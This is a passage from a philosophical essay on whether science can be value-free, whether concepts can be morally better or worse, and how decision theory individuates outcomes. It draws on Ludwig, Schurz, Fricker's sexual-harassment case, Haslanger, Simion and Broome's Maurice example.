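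Alexandrova argues that scientists shouldn't try to eliminate mixed claims, and that we need principles for using them legitimately. In her favour, a transport minister who asks whether commuting is bad for people doesn't ultimately care how they rate their life satisfaction out of 10. She can use the finding only if life satisfaction has something to do with well-being, so somebody has to judge whether it does. But if the researchers follow Schurz's advice, the minister will at least know that a judgement is needed and can make her own. If they report only that commuting reduces well-being, she may adopt their judgement without noticing.

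Ludwig includes the statement that 35.9 per cent of adults in the United States are obese among those whose truth depends on an ontological choice. Obesity looks like a more straightforward case because doctors can calculate a body-mass index by dividing a person's weight in kilograms by the square of their height in metres. If "obese" means having an index above 30, the threshold for someone 1.80 metres tall is 97.2 kilograms. At that height, a muscular rower who weighs 100 kilograms counts as obese, but an inactive man who weighs 95 kilograms and has a lot of fat around his organs doesn't.

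A doctor can say that the index has put both men in the wrong group if obesity means an unhealthy excess of fat, but not if it means only an index above 30. She could avoid the problem by reporting only how many people have an index above 30, but people want that figure mostly because they think it tells them about health. To know how well it does so, they need the concept of an unhealthy excess of fat, which the index was meant to replace.

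The threshold also groups together people who differ. Someone with an index of 31 is in the same group as someone with an index of 45, but in a different group from someone with an index of 29. If a health service that treats everyone above the line lowered it to 28, it would reach more people who need treatment, but it would also treat and worry more people who would have been fine without it. Where to draw the line therefore depends on how much these benefits and harms matter, although the number of people above any given line does not.

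### Tossing a coin

Scientists could also choose their categories at random, as the gatherer did when she tossed a coin between poison and dye. Gregor Betz, who defends the value-free ideal, argues in a passage quoted by Ward that if a scientist rolls a die to settle an arbitrary choice, it is hard to see which value judgement she has made. Ward calls this the randomizer reply. Its defenders deny only that values *have* to settle the choice, and aren't recommending that scientists choose at random.

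A biologist who chose between two species concepts by tossing a coin would be in the gatherer's position. She might not favour either concept, but the survival of the Alabama sturgeon could still depend on the toss.

Magnus illustrates his objection to the reply with a choice between two restaurants. If he tosses a coin, a full explanation of where he had lunch includes his wish not to spend too long deciding. Ward replies that this doesn't yet show that the choice of restaurant is value-laden too. Even if only non-epistemic values could justify using a coin, Magnus would need a further argument to show that every choice made with it needs the same justification.

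The randomizer reply is a weaker objection to Ludwig than to philosophers who say that values are inevitable, since his premise is only that ontological choices often depend on them. Someone must also list the options before a coin toss can decide between them. Biologists have a short list of species concepts because earlier biologists thought these were worth developing, and if Kitcher is right, they thought so partly because of what people cared about. A researcher who picked a definition of domestic violence at random from all possible definitions would almost certainly get an unusable one.

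### Getting closer to the ideal

According to Menon and Stegenga, Betz's main defence of the value-free ideal is that scientists should weaken their claims until everyone with reasonable values would accept them on the evidence. If people can't agree on an exact probability, scientists should give a range, and if people can't agree on a range, scientists may have to list the serious possibilities instead. Betz takes the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his model. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to "translate" claims. Menon and Stegenga add that a claim can become too weak to act on.

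They think hedging can also help with categories. An economist may want to show that poverty in the 1980s was greater in Britain than in France, and find a definition that gives this result. If other reasonable definitions give the opposite result, she should say so. Schurz gives an example from policy advice. In December 2020, Germany's national academy of sciences declared a hard lockdown "absolutely necessary" from a scientific point of view. A year later, it set out two options, one of which restricted contact only for unvaccinated people. Schurz prefers the second statement because people who weighed health and freedom differently could reject the academy's favoured option without rejecting the science.

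Menon and Stegenga accept, at least for the sake of argument, that science can't be entirely free of values and would be worse if it were. They still think scientists should act as if value-free science were the right goal. They imagine someone looking for treasure in a featureless desert. The only landmark is a red rock, which is full of snakes and lies beyond a crevasse that nobody can cross. The treasure is at the closest reachable point to the rock, so the best way to find it is to head for the rock. Scientists are in a similar position because they can't tell in advance which influences they will be able to remove. Before R. A. Fisher introduced random assignment into experiments, for example, researchers could hardly have seen how much their selection of subjects was biasing their results.

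This seems to be good advice for economists, who lose little by saying which kind of poverty they mean. It helps less when a decision depends on how a single word is defined. If a law protects endangered species, biologists can report that a population of fish counts as a species on one concept and not on another, but someone still has to decide whether the law protects it. Scientists can keep to the value-free ideal by leaving that decision to a court or a legislature, as Betz would probably prefer, but the choice of concept still has the same consequences for the fish.

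A further question is whose values should count, whoever makes the choice. Ludwig says that giving up the value-free ideal doesn't mean accepting every social value in every context, but he offers no general rule for telling which ones to accept. Schurz raises this problem for opponents of neutrality, who criticise drug companies for letting profit influence their research while holding that some influence of values is unavoidable. Some reply that scientists should rely on democratic values. Schurz objects that people in a divided democracy disagree about what those are, and that textbooks would need rewriting after each change of government. His objection is strongest if values can change which results scientists accept. If values affect only which categories scientists use, a change of government might lead to different statistics without making the old ones false.

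Values may also pose more of a problem in some fields than in others. Torsten Wilholt (2025), in *Degrees of Value-Ladenness and Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, argues that research can be more or less value-laden. He focuses on inductive risk, particularly how researchers balance the reliability of positive results, the reliability of negative results and what he calls productivity, the rate at which they get any results at all. When Fisher worked on crops, repeating an experiment usually meant waiting a year, and using more land made it harder to keep the soil uniform, so he settled for a standard that chance alone would meet one time in twenty. One of the teams that found the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, waited until the chance of getting such a strong signal from background noise was about 3 in 10 million. Taking another month to collect data would have made no difference that anyone cared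 about, so the physicists did not face a hard choice between speed and reliability.

One could extend Wilholt's point to categories, though Wilholt doesn't. Every serious species concept puts tigers and sturgeons in different species, so a biologist can say they are different without making a hard choice. The choice of concept matters more for Bengal and Sumatran tigers, which some concepts put in one species and others in two, and it matters even more when a law depends on the answer.

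Wilholt also warns that to get such clean results, physicists often have to study things they can isolate in a laboratory, which may not be the things that matter most outside it. He regards this choice of subject as value-laden too. Someone who avoids disputes about well-being by studying only ratings out of 10 makes the same kind of choice. Her results may be accurate and free of value judgements, but she has chosen to answer a different question from the minister's.

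Ludwig's argument therefore fails against the ideal as Schurz, and Menon and Stegenga, understand it, because values don't make a statement true or false once it is clear which concept the speaker is using. But his cases show that scientists can choose their concepts well or badly even when everything they say is true. If the zoo wants to know which of its tigers it can breed together, and a biologist replies that it has two phylogenetic species, her reply is true but doesn't answer the question.

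## Whether a concept can be morally better or worse

The biologist who gave the zoo a true but useless answer chose her concept badly by a practical standard. Some philosophers think people can also go morally wrong in the concepts they use, or fail to use, without believing anything false. In 2013 Alexis Burgess and David Plunkett named the study of such questions "conceptual ethics". McPherson and Plunkett (2022), in *Normative standards and the epistemology of conceptual ethics*, count it as a branch of normative inquiry and include the question of what we should mean by our words. Conceptual engineers also design new concepts or repair old ones and try to get people to adopt them.

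The "ethics" in "conceptual ethics" covers more than morality. McPherson and Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual Ethics and the Methodology of Normative Inquiry*, allow that in some contexts we should perhaps use the concepts that best match the world's structure, whether or not doing so improves our lives. Sider's argument about joints is therefore part of conceptual ethics, though it isn't a moral argument. Moral complaints about a concept usually concern its effects, the virtues or duties of its users, or what happens to people who lack it.

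### Judging a concept by its effects

As Simion (2018) reports in *The 'Should' in Conceptual Engineering*, Herman Cappelen thinks a concept can need repair because its use has bad moral, political or social effects, even if nothing is wrong with its meaning. One example is a concept of marriage that leaves out same-sex couples. Psychologists and sociologists would have to measure the size of these effects, but a case that Queloz discusses shows that a small difference can have large effects.

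Suppose a Roman slave has a kindly master who never interferes with him. If liberty means only that nobody interferes with you, the slave has it. Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner prefer a concept of liberty that also requires that nobody be able to interfere with you at will. By that concept the slave isn't free, since his master could start interfering whenever he likes. Now suppose a company collects personal data about millions of people and has never used it against any of them. A customer who uses the first concept may see no threat to her liberty, while one who uses the second may see reason to protest, even though they agree about what the company has done.

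The obvious way to judge concepts by their effects is to ask which ones make people's lives go best. Queloz (2024), in *Virtues, Rights, or Consequences?*, considers a utilitarian version, which favours the concepts whose general use tends to produce the most welfare. These concepts need not be about welfare. For example, people who think in terms of promises may do more good than people who calculate each time whether to keep their word.

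Queloz has several doubts about judging concepts by the welfare they produce. This approach assumes that only welfare ultimately matters. It also asks people to take promises seriously while believing that promises don't really matter, and he doubts that anyone who thought about it could keep this up for long. His last doubt concerns how much weight a reason for using a concept should have. Learning that there is a human being in a burning building is enough to make us send help, and we wouldn't call that help back if a utilitarian told us that a neighbouring concept would produce more welfare than *human being*.

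Queloz's own proposal is to ask whether using a concept serves concerns that we have independently of it, which could include other people's rights and telling the truth as well as welfare. We can question any of these concerns, but we use the concepts and concerns we are more confident in to assess the ones we are less sure of. The concerns must be independent of the concept because otherwise any concept that applied to something could justify itself. An inquisitor could say that we need the concept of blasphemy because there is so much blasphemy.

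On Queloz's approach, we should lose confidence in a concept if it turns out to serve a sinister concern. But the concept "poisonous" serves the poisoner's concern as well as the cook's. The cook can use Queloz's test to see that it makes sense for her to think in terms of poison, and her friends can use it to see what is wrong with the poisoner's reasons for doing so. It is less clear that the test can yield a single moral verdict on the concept that the cook and the poisoner share.

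### Virtues, duties and rights

One could instead ask which concepts a good person would use, though Queloz finds that virtues and concepts don't correspond neatly. A benevolent woman gives away her coat because someone else is cold, and need not think about benevolence. A man who says something because it is the modest thing to say is not being modest. Truthful people do need the concept of truth, but so do liars. So a virtue can give someone a reason to acquire certain concepts, but having them doesn't make anyone virtuous.

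Duties provide a tighter argument. If someone has a duty and needs a certain concept to recognise when it arises or what it requires, she seems to have a duty to use that concept. The dyer who gives his leftover mushrooms to a neighbour has a duty not to poison her, and he can't be sure of fulfilling it if he hasn't sorted them. It would follow that he ought to track poison, whether or not he cares about her. But he could also fulfil his duty by throwing the leftovers away, so the argument supports a duty to track poison only if he keeps giving her mushrooms. Most duties probably leave people some choice of this kind.

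People may also have rights to concepts. Nicholas Smyth, whom Queloz discusses, argues that some concepts, such as *gay* and *black*, are indispensable to who some people are, and that these people have a right to live in a community that generally respects those classifications. Such a right would count against a philosopher's proposal that everyone give them up. Queloz suggests that citizens might also have a right to acquire the concepts they need to recognise an abuse of power. He admits that this approach doesn't extend to most of our vocabulary, since it makes little sense to speak of a duty or a right to use the concept *chair*.

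### Before the term "sexual harassment"

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes what can happen to people who lack a concept. In the 1970s Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University, where a senior scientist kept brushing against her and once forced kisses on her in a lift. The strain made her ill. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. She didn't know how to describe what had happened and gave "personal reasons", and the authorities turned her down. Some women who met to support her found that nearly all of them had been through something similar. They considered terms such as "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

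Fricker calls this a hermeneutical injustice. Its victims can't make proper sense of an important part of their lives, or can't get others to understand it, because people like them have had too little influence on the concepts everyone shares. The scientist also lacked the concept, but he lost nothing by that and may even have gained from it.

Wood could have listed everything the man did, but she had no way to group his acts with what other women had put up with from their bosses, as a single kind of wrong and a good reason to leave a job. Under the concepts available to the official, the same events counted as "flirting" or "personal reasons", along with many harmless things. A defender of the separation view can say that the harm was there all along, and that anyone who cared about women's lives had reason to look for it. That seems right, but a defender who says this concedes that a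 society can fail people by not drawing certain distinctions, however accurate its records are.

It is less clear whether the women discovered something or made it. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a book by Matthew Congdon, he thinks people use new moral concepts to track moral reality and also help create that reality by living in the light of those concepts. The concept of sexual harassment seems to fit this view. The man's behaviour was wrong before anyone had a name for it, but employers could not adopt a rule against it until someone had decided roughly what counted as harassment.

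### Haslanger on gender and race

Wood and her supporters created a concept that had been missing. In 2000, the American philosopher Sally Haslanger proposed a similar project for concepts we already have. In *Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them to Be?* she asked what we want these concepts for, and whether others would serve our legitimate purposes better. She called such a project ameliorative because it aims to improve a concept rather than describe how people use it now. Her own purpose was to understand and fight injustice.

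Haslanger defined a woman as someone who is systematically subordinated in some respect, for example economically or legally, and whom people single out for this treatment because of real or imagined bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. Similarly, she defined a race as a group whose members have a subordinate or privileged position, and whom people mark out for it by bodily features that they take as evidence of ancestry from a certain part of the world.

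If we adopted these definitions, a campaigner could state directly what she objects to. Haslanger could also write that feminists should hope for a day "when there are no more women", meaning a day when females would still exist but nobody would be subordinated in this way. One drawback is that a queen whom nobody subordinates would not be a woman. Another is that the claim that women are subordinated would become true by definition, so anyone who wanted to find out how many female people are subordinated would need another concept. Haslanger keeps "female" for this kind of purpose. Smyth would also object that many people have built their lives around being women in the ordinary sense, and that philosophers have no right to take that away from them.

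### Whether "cruel" comes apart

Haslanger deliberately built a moral concern into her definitions. Many everyday concepts, such as *disloyal*, *cowardly*, *chaste* and *kitsch*, already seem to contain an evaluation. Philosophers call these thick concepts. Someone who hears that a man was disloyal has a reason to think less of him, and also knows more about what he did than someone who hears only that he acted badly. Bernard Williams described such concepts as both world-guided and action-guiding. The facts largely determine whether such a concept applies, and when it does, people who live by it have a reason to act.

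If the separation view is right, we should be able to divide "cruel" into a neutral description and an attitude of disapproval. Nagel thought this possible in principle, but he didn't supply the description. "Causes pain" is too broad, since dentists cause pain. "Causes unnecessary pain" is closer, but we would still have to say what makes pain necessary. And a father who reads his daughter's diary aloud at dinner may be cruel without causing pain in the ordinary sense.

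The philosopher John McDowell argued in the early 1980s that there may be no such neutral description. Suppose a man sees no point in condemning cruelty and tries to learn the word by studying a list of acts that others have called cruel. According to McDowell, the acts may have nothing in common except what someone who understood the condemnation would see in them. If so, the man can memorise the list, but he won't know what to say about the diary. Philosophers call the extension of such a concept, the set of things it applies to, shapeless without the evaluation.

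A person can recognise cruelty without disapproving of it. Williams pointed out that an ethnographer can learn to apply the ethical concepts of a society whose values she rejects, much as an outsider can understand the Shabbat. A torturer can do the same with "cruel", and may be very good at it. So the shapelessness argument, if it works, shows that people must understand an evaluation to master the concept, not that they must share it. The argument therefore doesn't refute the separation view as a claim about what each person has to care about. The view is less plausible as a claim about the concept, because if nobody disapproved of cruel acts, nothing would unite them as a kind.

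Its defenders can reply that the same is largely true of "poisonous", because only their effect on human biochemistry unites the many poisonous fungi. Perhaps "cruel" just means "tending to provoke a certain kind of disapproval in people like us", which is still a description. But the reformers who first said it was cruel to beat schoolchildren were disagreeing with people like them. They thought it had been cruel all along, whatever anyone had felt about it. A doctor can settle whether a mushroom is poisonous by finding out what it does to the body, but the reformers couldn't have settled their dispute by learning what most people disapproved of.

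Pekka Väyrynen's *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) offers another reply. Väyrynen accepts that people who call a show lewd usually convey disapproval, but he argues that the disapproval comes from how they use the word and isn't part of its meaning. Part of his evidence is that the disapproval remains when a speaker denies that the show is lewd or asks whether it is. Someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual display won't want to say either "It is lewd" or "It isn't lewd", because both suggest that lewdness would be a fault.

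In 1895, during a libel case Oscar Wilde had brought, the defence barrister pressed him to say whether a certain story was blasphemous. Wilde readily called it badly written and disgusting, but he would not say whether it was blasphemous, and told the barrister that the word was not one of his. As Queloz explains, Wilde knew that the story met any ordinary definition of blasphemy. He refused to judge art in anything but aesthetic terms.

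Wilde's refusal makes sense whether the condemnation is part of the meaning of "blasphemous" or only of its use. If Väyrynen is right, the separation view can keep its neutral meanings. It still lacks a neutral rule for applying "cruel" to the diary, but that may have nothing to do with values, since nobody has a neat rule for "game" or "furniture" either. McDowell's argument is strong only if evaluation explains how people apply a concept to new cases, and the failure to find definitions isn't enough to show that it does.

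### Whether moral gains can pay for lost knowledge

Simion argues that moral benefits aren't enough to justify changing a concept if we would know less about the world as a result. Her example is "deer", which covers roe deer, red deer and others. Up to 90 per cent of roe deer die in their first year. Suppose that hunting laws treat all deer alike, so that roe deer get less protection than they need. This might be a moral reason to stop counting them as deer. Simion also imagines that excluding red deer from the concept would somehow help bumblebees, and so farmers. She thinks it would be wrong to spoil a good biological concept for a reason like this.

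Simion proposes that we should change a concept if and only if there is reason to do so all things considered and the change brings no epistemic loss. She thinks that concepts, like beliefs, have the function of representing the world. Moral benefits are then the wrong kind of reason for thinking one concept better than another, just as a blunt knife is not a better knife because it is safer to have around. Similarly, if a demon will punish you unless you desire a cup of mud, you have an excellent reason to desire it, but the mud is no more desirable than it was. A bribe can also give someone a reason to believe a falsehood without making it a good belief.

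Her constraint allows people to add distinctions. Legislators who want to protect roe deer, for example, can write a separate rule for them and go on calling them deer. This makes their partition finer, and nobody loses any knowledge. The constraint matters when people have to give up a distinction or move a boundary, as in Alexander and Davis's disagreement about whales.

Simion applies the same rule to "woman". If our present concept represented women perfectly well, she says, we should leave it alone even if it did social harm. But she thinks it more plausible that the concept does harm because it represents women badly. McKenna replies that the primary function of gender concepts, and of social-kind concepts in general, is to shape the world and not merely to represent it. Podosky (2018), in *Ideology and normativity*, would allow an epistemic loss when using the new concept can change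 the world so that the concept becomes accurate. For instance, people who counted same-sex couples as married before the law did were at first wrong about who was legally married. By talking and acting this way, they may have helped change the law so that they became right.

Using a concept can make it accurate in bad ways too. If teachers sort some children as unfit for education and stop teaching them, the children may end up knowing very little. So Podosky's exception needs an independent moral reason for the change, such as the one Simion's first condition provides. Simion accepts that if language helps to create social reality, changing a social concept may involve no loss of knowledge, in which case even a small benefit could justify the change. She says we should change the concept of money to bring down the price of tomatoes in New York, provided nothing worse happens elsewhere.

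Other critics would drop the absolute bar on losing knowledge and allow a loss when the moral gain is large enough to outweigh it. This suits agents with limits better. If the dyer can track only one distinction and switches to tracking poison for his neighbour's sake, he will know less about dye. Simion discusses shared concepts, not what one person attends to, but people who share a vocabulary also have limited time to learn it. If they could never accept a loss of knowledge, they would often have to keep whichever concepts they happened to start with.

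Simion and these critics disagree partly about what to call an improvement. She grants that revising a perfectly good concept would be permissible, all things considered, if millions of lives depended on it. She denies only that the revised concept would be better as a concept. Her critics can accept the comparison with the knife and still say that we choose our concepts for more than one purpose. On either view, a moral reason can bear on which concept people should use, so the choice carries moral weight.

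### Attending to the wrong truths

People can also go wrong with concepts that nobody wants to revise. In *Prejudice as the Misattribution of Salience*, the philosopher Jessie Munton argues that someone can be prejudiced without having any false or badly supported beliefs. The prejudice lies in how she has organised her information, which makes some of it come to mind more readily than the rest.

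A landlord might know the rate of unpaid rent in every district of his town, as well as the names of its best musicians and cooks. When he meets someone from one district, he thinks of unpaid rent, but with people from elsewhere he thinks of whatever is relevant to the conversation. His figures are accurate, and he may be scrupulously polite. On Munton's account, he is prejudiced if he gives undue prominence to the category of people from that district when organising what he knows. She regards this as an epistemic fault, though it is easy to see why his tenants would also have a moral complaint.

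It is hard to say when a category gets undue attention. An economist studying rent arrears in the same district should have the same figures in mind, and it would be odd to call her prejudiced. So the fault must lie in how poorly the landlord's pattern of attention suits the questions he faces, rather than in the figures or the concept of the district. Most of the questions he faces have nothing to do with rent.

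Iris Murdoch described how someone might correct such a pattern. In an example that Queloz retells, a woman finds her daughter-in-law vulgar, noisy and juvenile. Suspecting that she may be jealous, the woman decides to look again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple, cheerful and youthful. The daughter-in-law need not have changed. Murdoch thought that by the time we make a decision, the concepts through which we have been attending to people have already largely determined what we will decide. If that is right, it would be strange to hold people responsible for their decisions but never for what they attend to.

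Eve Kitsik argues that it can be a kind of paternalism for conceptual engineers to reshape other people's concepts to improve their inferences and attention. The engineers rely on assumptions about how those people's minds work instead of informing or persuading them. These people could reasonably feel that someone had interfered with their control over their own beliefs. This counts against such a project even if the new concept is better, though other considerations may outweigh it.

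### The concept or only its use

The landlord and the poisoner are both at fault for what they do with a concept that others use innocently. A concept may itself be objectionable, even though it does nothing until somebody uses it. One test is whether anyone could let the concept guide their feelings and decisions without sharing in the fault. The cook lets "poisonous" guide hers and does nothing wrong, so the poisoner's crime is no objection to the concept.

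Slurs are different. Matti Eklund, whose account Queloz discusses, holds that a concept is objectionable if using it presupposes a false normative claim. Someone who sincerely thinks of a woman as slutty presupposes that she deserves contempt for her behaviour. On this account, even a kind and well-informed user makes this mistake, because the presupposition is part of the concept. If Väyrynen's view of "lewd" extends to such words, the contempt belongs to the practice of using them, but anyone who sincerely joins in that practice still can't avoid it.

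Queloz thinks that accounts like Eklund's can be too comforting, because they treat an ethical failing as an intellectual error. They also miss some cases. Many people fit the concepts of masculinity and femininity, but Christine Korsgaard objects to these concepts because people stunt themselves trying to fit them. Rather than have a boy told that he is masculine after all, she would prefer that nobody talked that way. A historian may still need the concept of masculinity to explain why the boy's grandfather never cried, and she can use it without holding anyone to it. So Korsgaard's criticism applies to people who live by the concept, not to those who merely understand it. It is debatable whether it applies to everyone who lives by it, since some people seem to enjoy being masculine or feminine and ask nothing of anyone else.

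The answer can vary even between concepts that share a word, such as "race". If a concept of race assumes deep genetic divisions that don't exist, one can object that nothing falls under it. But Queloz points out that this objection doesn't apply to more superficial concepts, such as one that sorts people by how they look. Some people do look alike, so this concept is not empty. An official might use it to decide who may live where, and a researcher might use it to find out whether landlords turn some applicants away. To criticise the official, one has to consider his motives and what his sorting does to people.

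Wood's case fits neither description, because there was no concept yet to criticise or misuse. The fault lay in what her society's concepts left out and in whose experience had shaped them. It would be unfair to blame the official who read her form for lacking a concept that hardly anybody had, but one can still say that something was unjust.

### Which standards to use

McPherson and Plunkett argue that there is no general reason to expect conceptual ethics to be easier than the questions philosophers started with, though philosophers sometimes turn to it in that hope. Asking which concept of torture we should use, for example, may be no simpler than asking what torture is. If one definition sets a higher threshold for torture than another, we have to consider what rights people have and what protections their institutions should give them, which political philosophers were already debating,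 to choose between the two.

Anyone who evaluates a concept has to choose a standard, and some standards are silly, presumably including one by which physicists should use "electron" for breath mints. McPherson and Plunkett think we should look for standards that really matter, but people disagree about which these are. Judging concepts by how well they serve our goals doesn't help, because our goals may be confused or wicked. Adopting utilitarianism would simplify the calculations but wouldn't settle the matter, because people also disagree about whether utilitarianism is true.

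Conceptual ethics therefore faces the same difficulties as every other normative inquiry, and it may face one more. If we use our own moral standards to test those same standards, we seem to have no independent check on them. McPherson and Plunkett are cautiously optimistic that we are entitled to some trust in the concepts we start from. They also think that some cases are fairly easy. For example, certain slurs do such clear harm that we can conclude people should stop using them, whatever the right theory of morality is.

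Harder cases arise when people start out trusting different things. Queloz recommends using the concerns we are confident in to examine the concepts we are less sure of. Wilde was confident that we should judge art by its beauty, so he gave up "blasphemous" as a word for stories. The barrister who questioned him could have followed the same advice, started from a confident belief in piety, and given up the idea of purely aesthetic judgement instead.

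## Whether values can be stated before concepts are chosen

Wilde wanted to judge stories by their beauty and the barrister by their piety, and each needed the relevant concept to state his standard. Defenders of the separation view can accept this, but they think an agent can choose its concepts without making a value judgement. If they are right, an agent should be able to list the possible outcomes of its choices before it values any of them. The cook's payoffs were based on such a list, which had one entry for serving a safe mushroom, whether or not it yielded dye. Somebody had therefore already decided that dye didn't make a different outcome.

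### Maurice's holidays

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay when he could be in the mountains.

Most decision theorists think rational preferences are transitive, meaning that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should also prefer A to C. Maurice violates this requirement because he prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. No utility function can represent his preferences, because home would need a higher number than Rome, Rome a higher number than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher number than home.

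Preferences like these also seem to make him easy to exploit. Suppose he has arranged to stay at home. He would pay a little to go mountaineering instead, a little more to switch to Rome, and a little more to switch back to staying at home. He would then be staying at home, as he had first arranged, but with less money.

Yet Maurice has a sensible reason for each preference. He can reply that the list of outcomes was wrong, because staying home after turning down Rome is pleasant, while staying home after turning down the mountains is cowardly. If these are different outcomes, the following numbers fit all his preferences.

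| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having refused the mountains | 0 |

His preferences no longer form a cycle, and perhaps he can no longer be exploited. If he thinks that going home at the end of the trades would still mean backing out of the mountains, he will keep the trip to Rome.

### When any difference will do

Philosophers call this move reindividuation because it changes which differences make two results of a choice count as different outcomes. Broome saw that it is too permissive, since it can make any choices between pairs of options consistent with transitivity. Suppose Maurice labels every holiday with the one he turned down to get it. His three choices then involve six outcomes, each of which appears in only one choice. Transitivity constrains choices only when they have outcomes in common, so it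 does not constrain his.

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives an example of someone whose preferences shouldn't count as consistent just because the outcomes are redescribed. Herb is choosing shares and wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when he could have Renault. His preferences seem circular, but if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, they are as consistent as Maurice's.

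Broome's solution is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, Maurice has a justifier and may count "home" as two outcomes. Herb has none, since a Fiat share earns the same return whatever else he could have bought. In another version of Broome's solution, people may distinguish as many outcomes as they like but must be indifferent between outcomes with no justifier between them. He thinks the two versions are equivalent.

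Both versions require a judgement about what it is rational to care about before anyone can check whether Maurice is consistent. This is a problem for a popular view that goes back to David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome describes a moderate Humean as someone who thinks that no single preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your little finger, but that some combinations of preferences are. Broome argues that she can't hold both claims. Unless she accepts that some preferences are irrational on their own, she can't stop people from splitting outcomes as they please, and then no combination of practical preferences is irrational either.

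Decision theorists often rely on judgements like Broome's without mentioning them. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) discusses an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the first programme is described as one in which 400 people will die, and the second as one with a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will, most people prefer the second. Theorists usually call this inconsistent. Mamou points out that they are assuming people care only about how many live and die, so that "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the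 same outcome. Most of us would agree, mainly because we can't see why anyone should care about the difference.

It is harder to say whether other differences are justifiers. Filipović imagines that Maurice isn't worried about cowardice but knows that at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to go and see some. If feeling silly is a justifier, Herb's hatred seems to be one too, since both are unpleasant feelings that come from comparing an option with a particular alternative. If feeling silly isn't a justifier, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore a feeling that matters to him. Broome ties justifiers to whatever makes an outcome better or worse, but it is hard to tell whether the silliness makes the holiday worse without first deciding whether Maurice is right to mind it.

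### Letting preferences do the splitting

The American philosopher James Dreier replied in 1996 that we can use Maurice's own preferences to determine whether to split an outcome, without deciding whether cowardice is worth caring about. If he cares that staying at home would mean refusing the mountains, there are two outcomes for him. If he hadn't noticed the connection, or doesn't care about it, there is only one, and his preferences are irrational after all.

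Dreier also thinks that transitivity still rules out some preferences. On the numbers above, Maurice should prefer staying at home without being a coward, at 3, to mountaineering, at 1. He can never face this choice, because being offered mountaineering makes staying at home cowardly. But he can imagine it, and Dreier calls a preference between outcomes like these non-practical. If Maurice finds that he would still choose mountaineering if staying at home were not cowardly, his preferences form a cycle even on the longer list.

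The drawback is that only preferences about impossible choices remain open to criticism. Herb can add the ones he needs to pass Dreier's test by saying that he would prefer Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault to Volkswagen, and Filipović thinks he might well say so, given how he feels. Nothing Herb actually does with his money can then be criticized. Broome had predicted this, saying that even a moderate Humean must allow people any pattern of practical preferences.

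Showing that Maurice has no preference between some options doesn't show that he is irrational either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think rationality doesn't require people to have a preference between every two options. Most decision theorists require only that the missing preferences could be added without breaking any other requirement, and someone who has labelled every option with its alternative can always do this.

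Mamou objects that Dreier's test may also be applied to the wrong outcome. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for other reasons. She loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and stays at home rather than go to Rome because she gets homesick in Italy when she knows she could have stayed. For her, "Rome" is the outcome that needs splitting, so asking how she feels about staying at home without cowardice doesn't help. Dreier could reply that she should consider all the imaginary comparisons. Mamou doubts that people must evaluate so many impossible choices before they can settle on a description of a possible one.

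Mamou's own defence of the Humean is that decision theory doesn't choose the description. It takes as given a description that contains everything the agent cares about, and is used only to work out what follows. Maurice is irrational if home, Rome and mountaineering are all that matter to him, but not if cowardice matters too. Mamou thinks a separate theory should settle which description is right, which keeps decision theory neutral by moving the difficulty to that other theory. Mamou expects the other theory to need notions of care and relevance that decision theory doesn't have, so listing the outcomes would already involve caring. Filipović adds that if the agent's own interests determine what is relevant, Herb's labels are as relevant as Maurice's. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in only some kinds of decision.

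### What counts as the same choice

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued in 1993 that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent by looking only at the choices. A person can contradict himself by asserting something and then denying it, but choices are not assertions. To judge whether they are consistent, we also need to know something else, such as what the person is trying to do or which rules of politeness he follows.

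Mamou gives a version of one of Sen's examples. A guest chooses between two pieces of fruit, and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the big apple and the small one, he politely takes the small one. These choices would be inconsistent if he only wanted as much apple as possible, but they make sense if he likes big apples and wants to be polite. Sen's argument doesn't settle whether Broome or Dreier is right, because the thing outside the choices that makes sense of them could be a standard everyone should meet or simply what this guest wants. Either way, someone who only had a record of which fruit he took couldn't list his outcomes.

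Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory may seem to avoid the need for a list. In his theory, people value propositions, and a proposition's value is the average value of the more specific ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. When half the mushrooms were poisonous, serving an unsorted one was worth −4 to the cook, the average of 4 for a safe one and −12 for a poisonous one. She gets the same figure if she first divides the mushrooms by dye. Jeffrey's agent can therefore value things at any level of detail, even if no level is the most detailed. For Maurice, "staying at home" would have a value between 0 and 3, depending on how likely it is to be cowardly.

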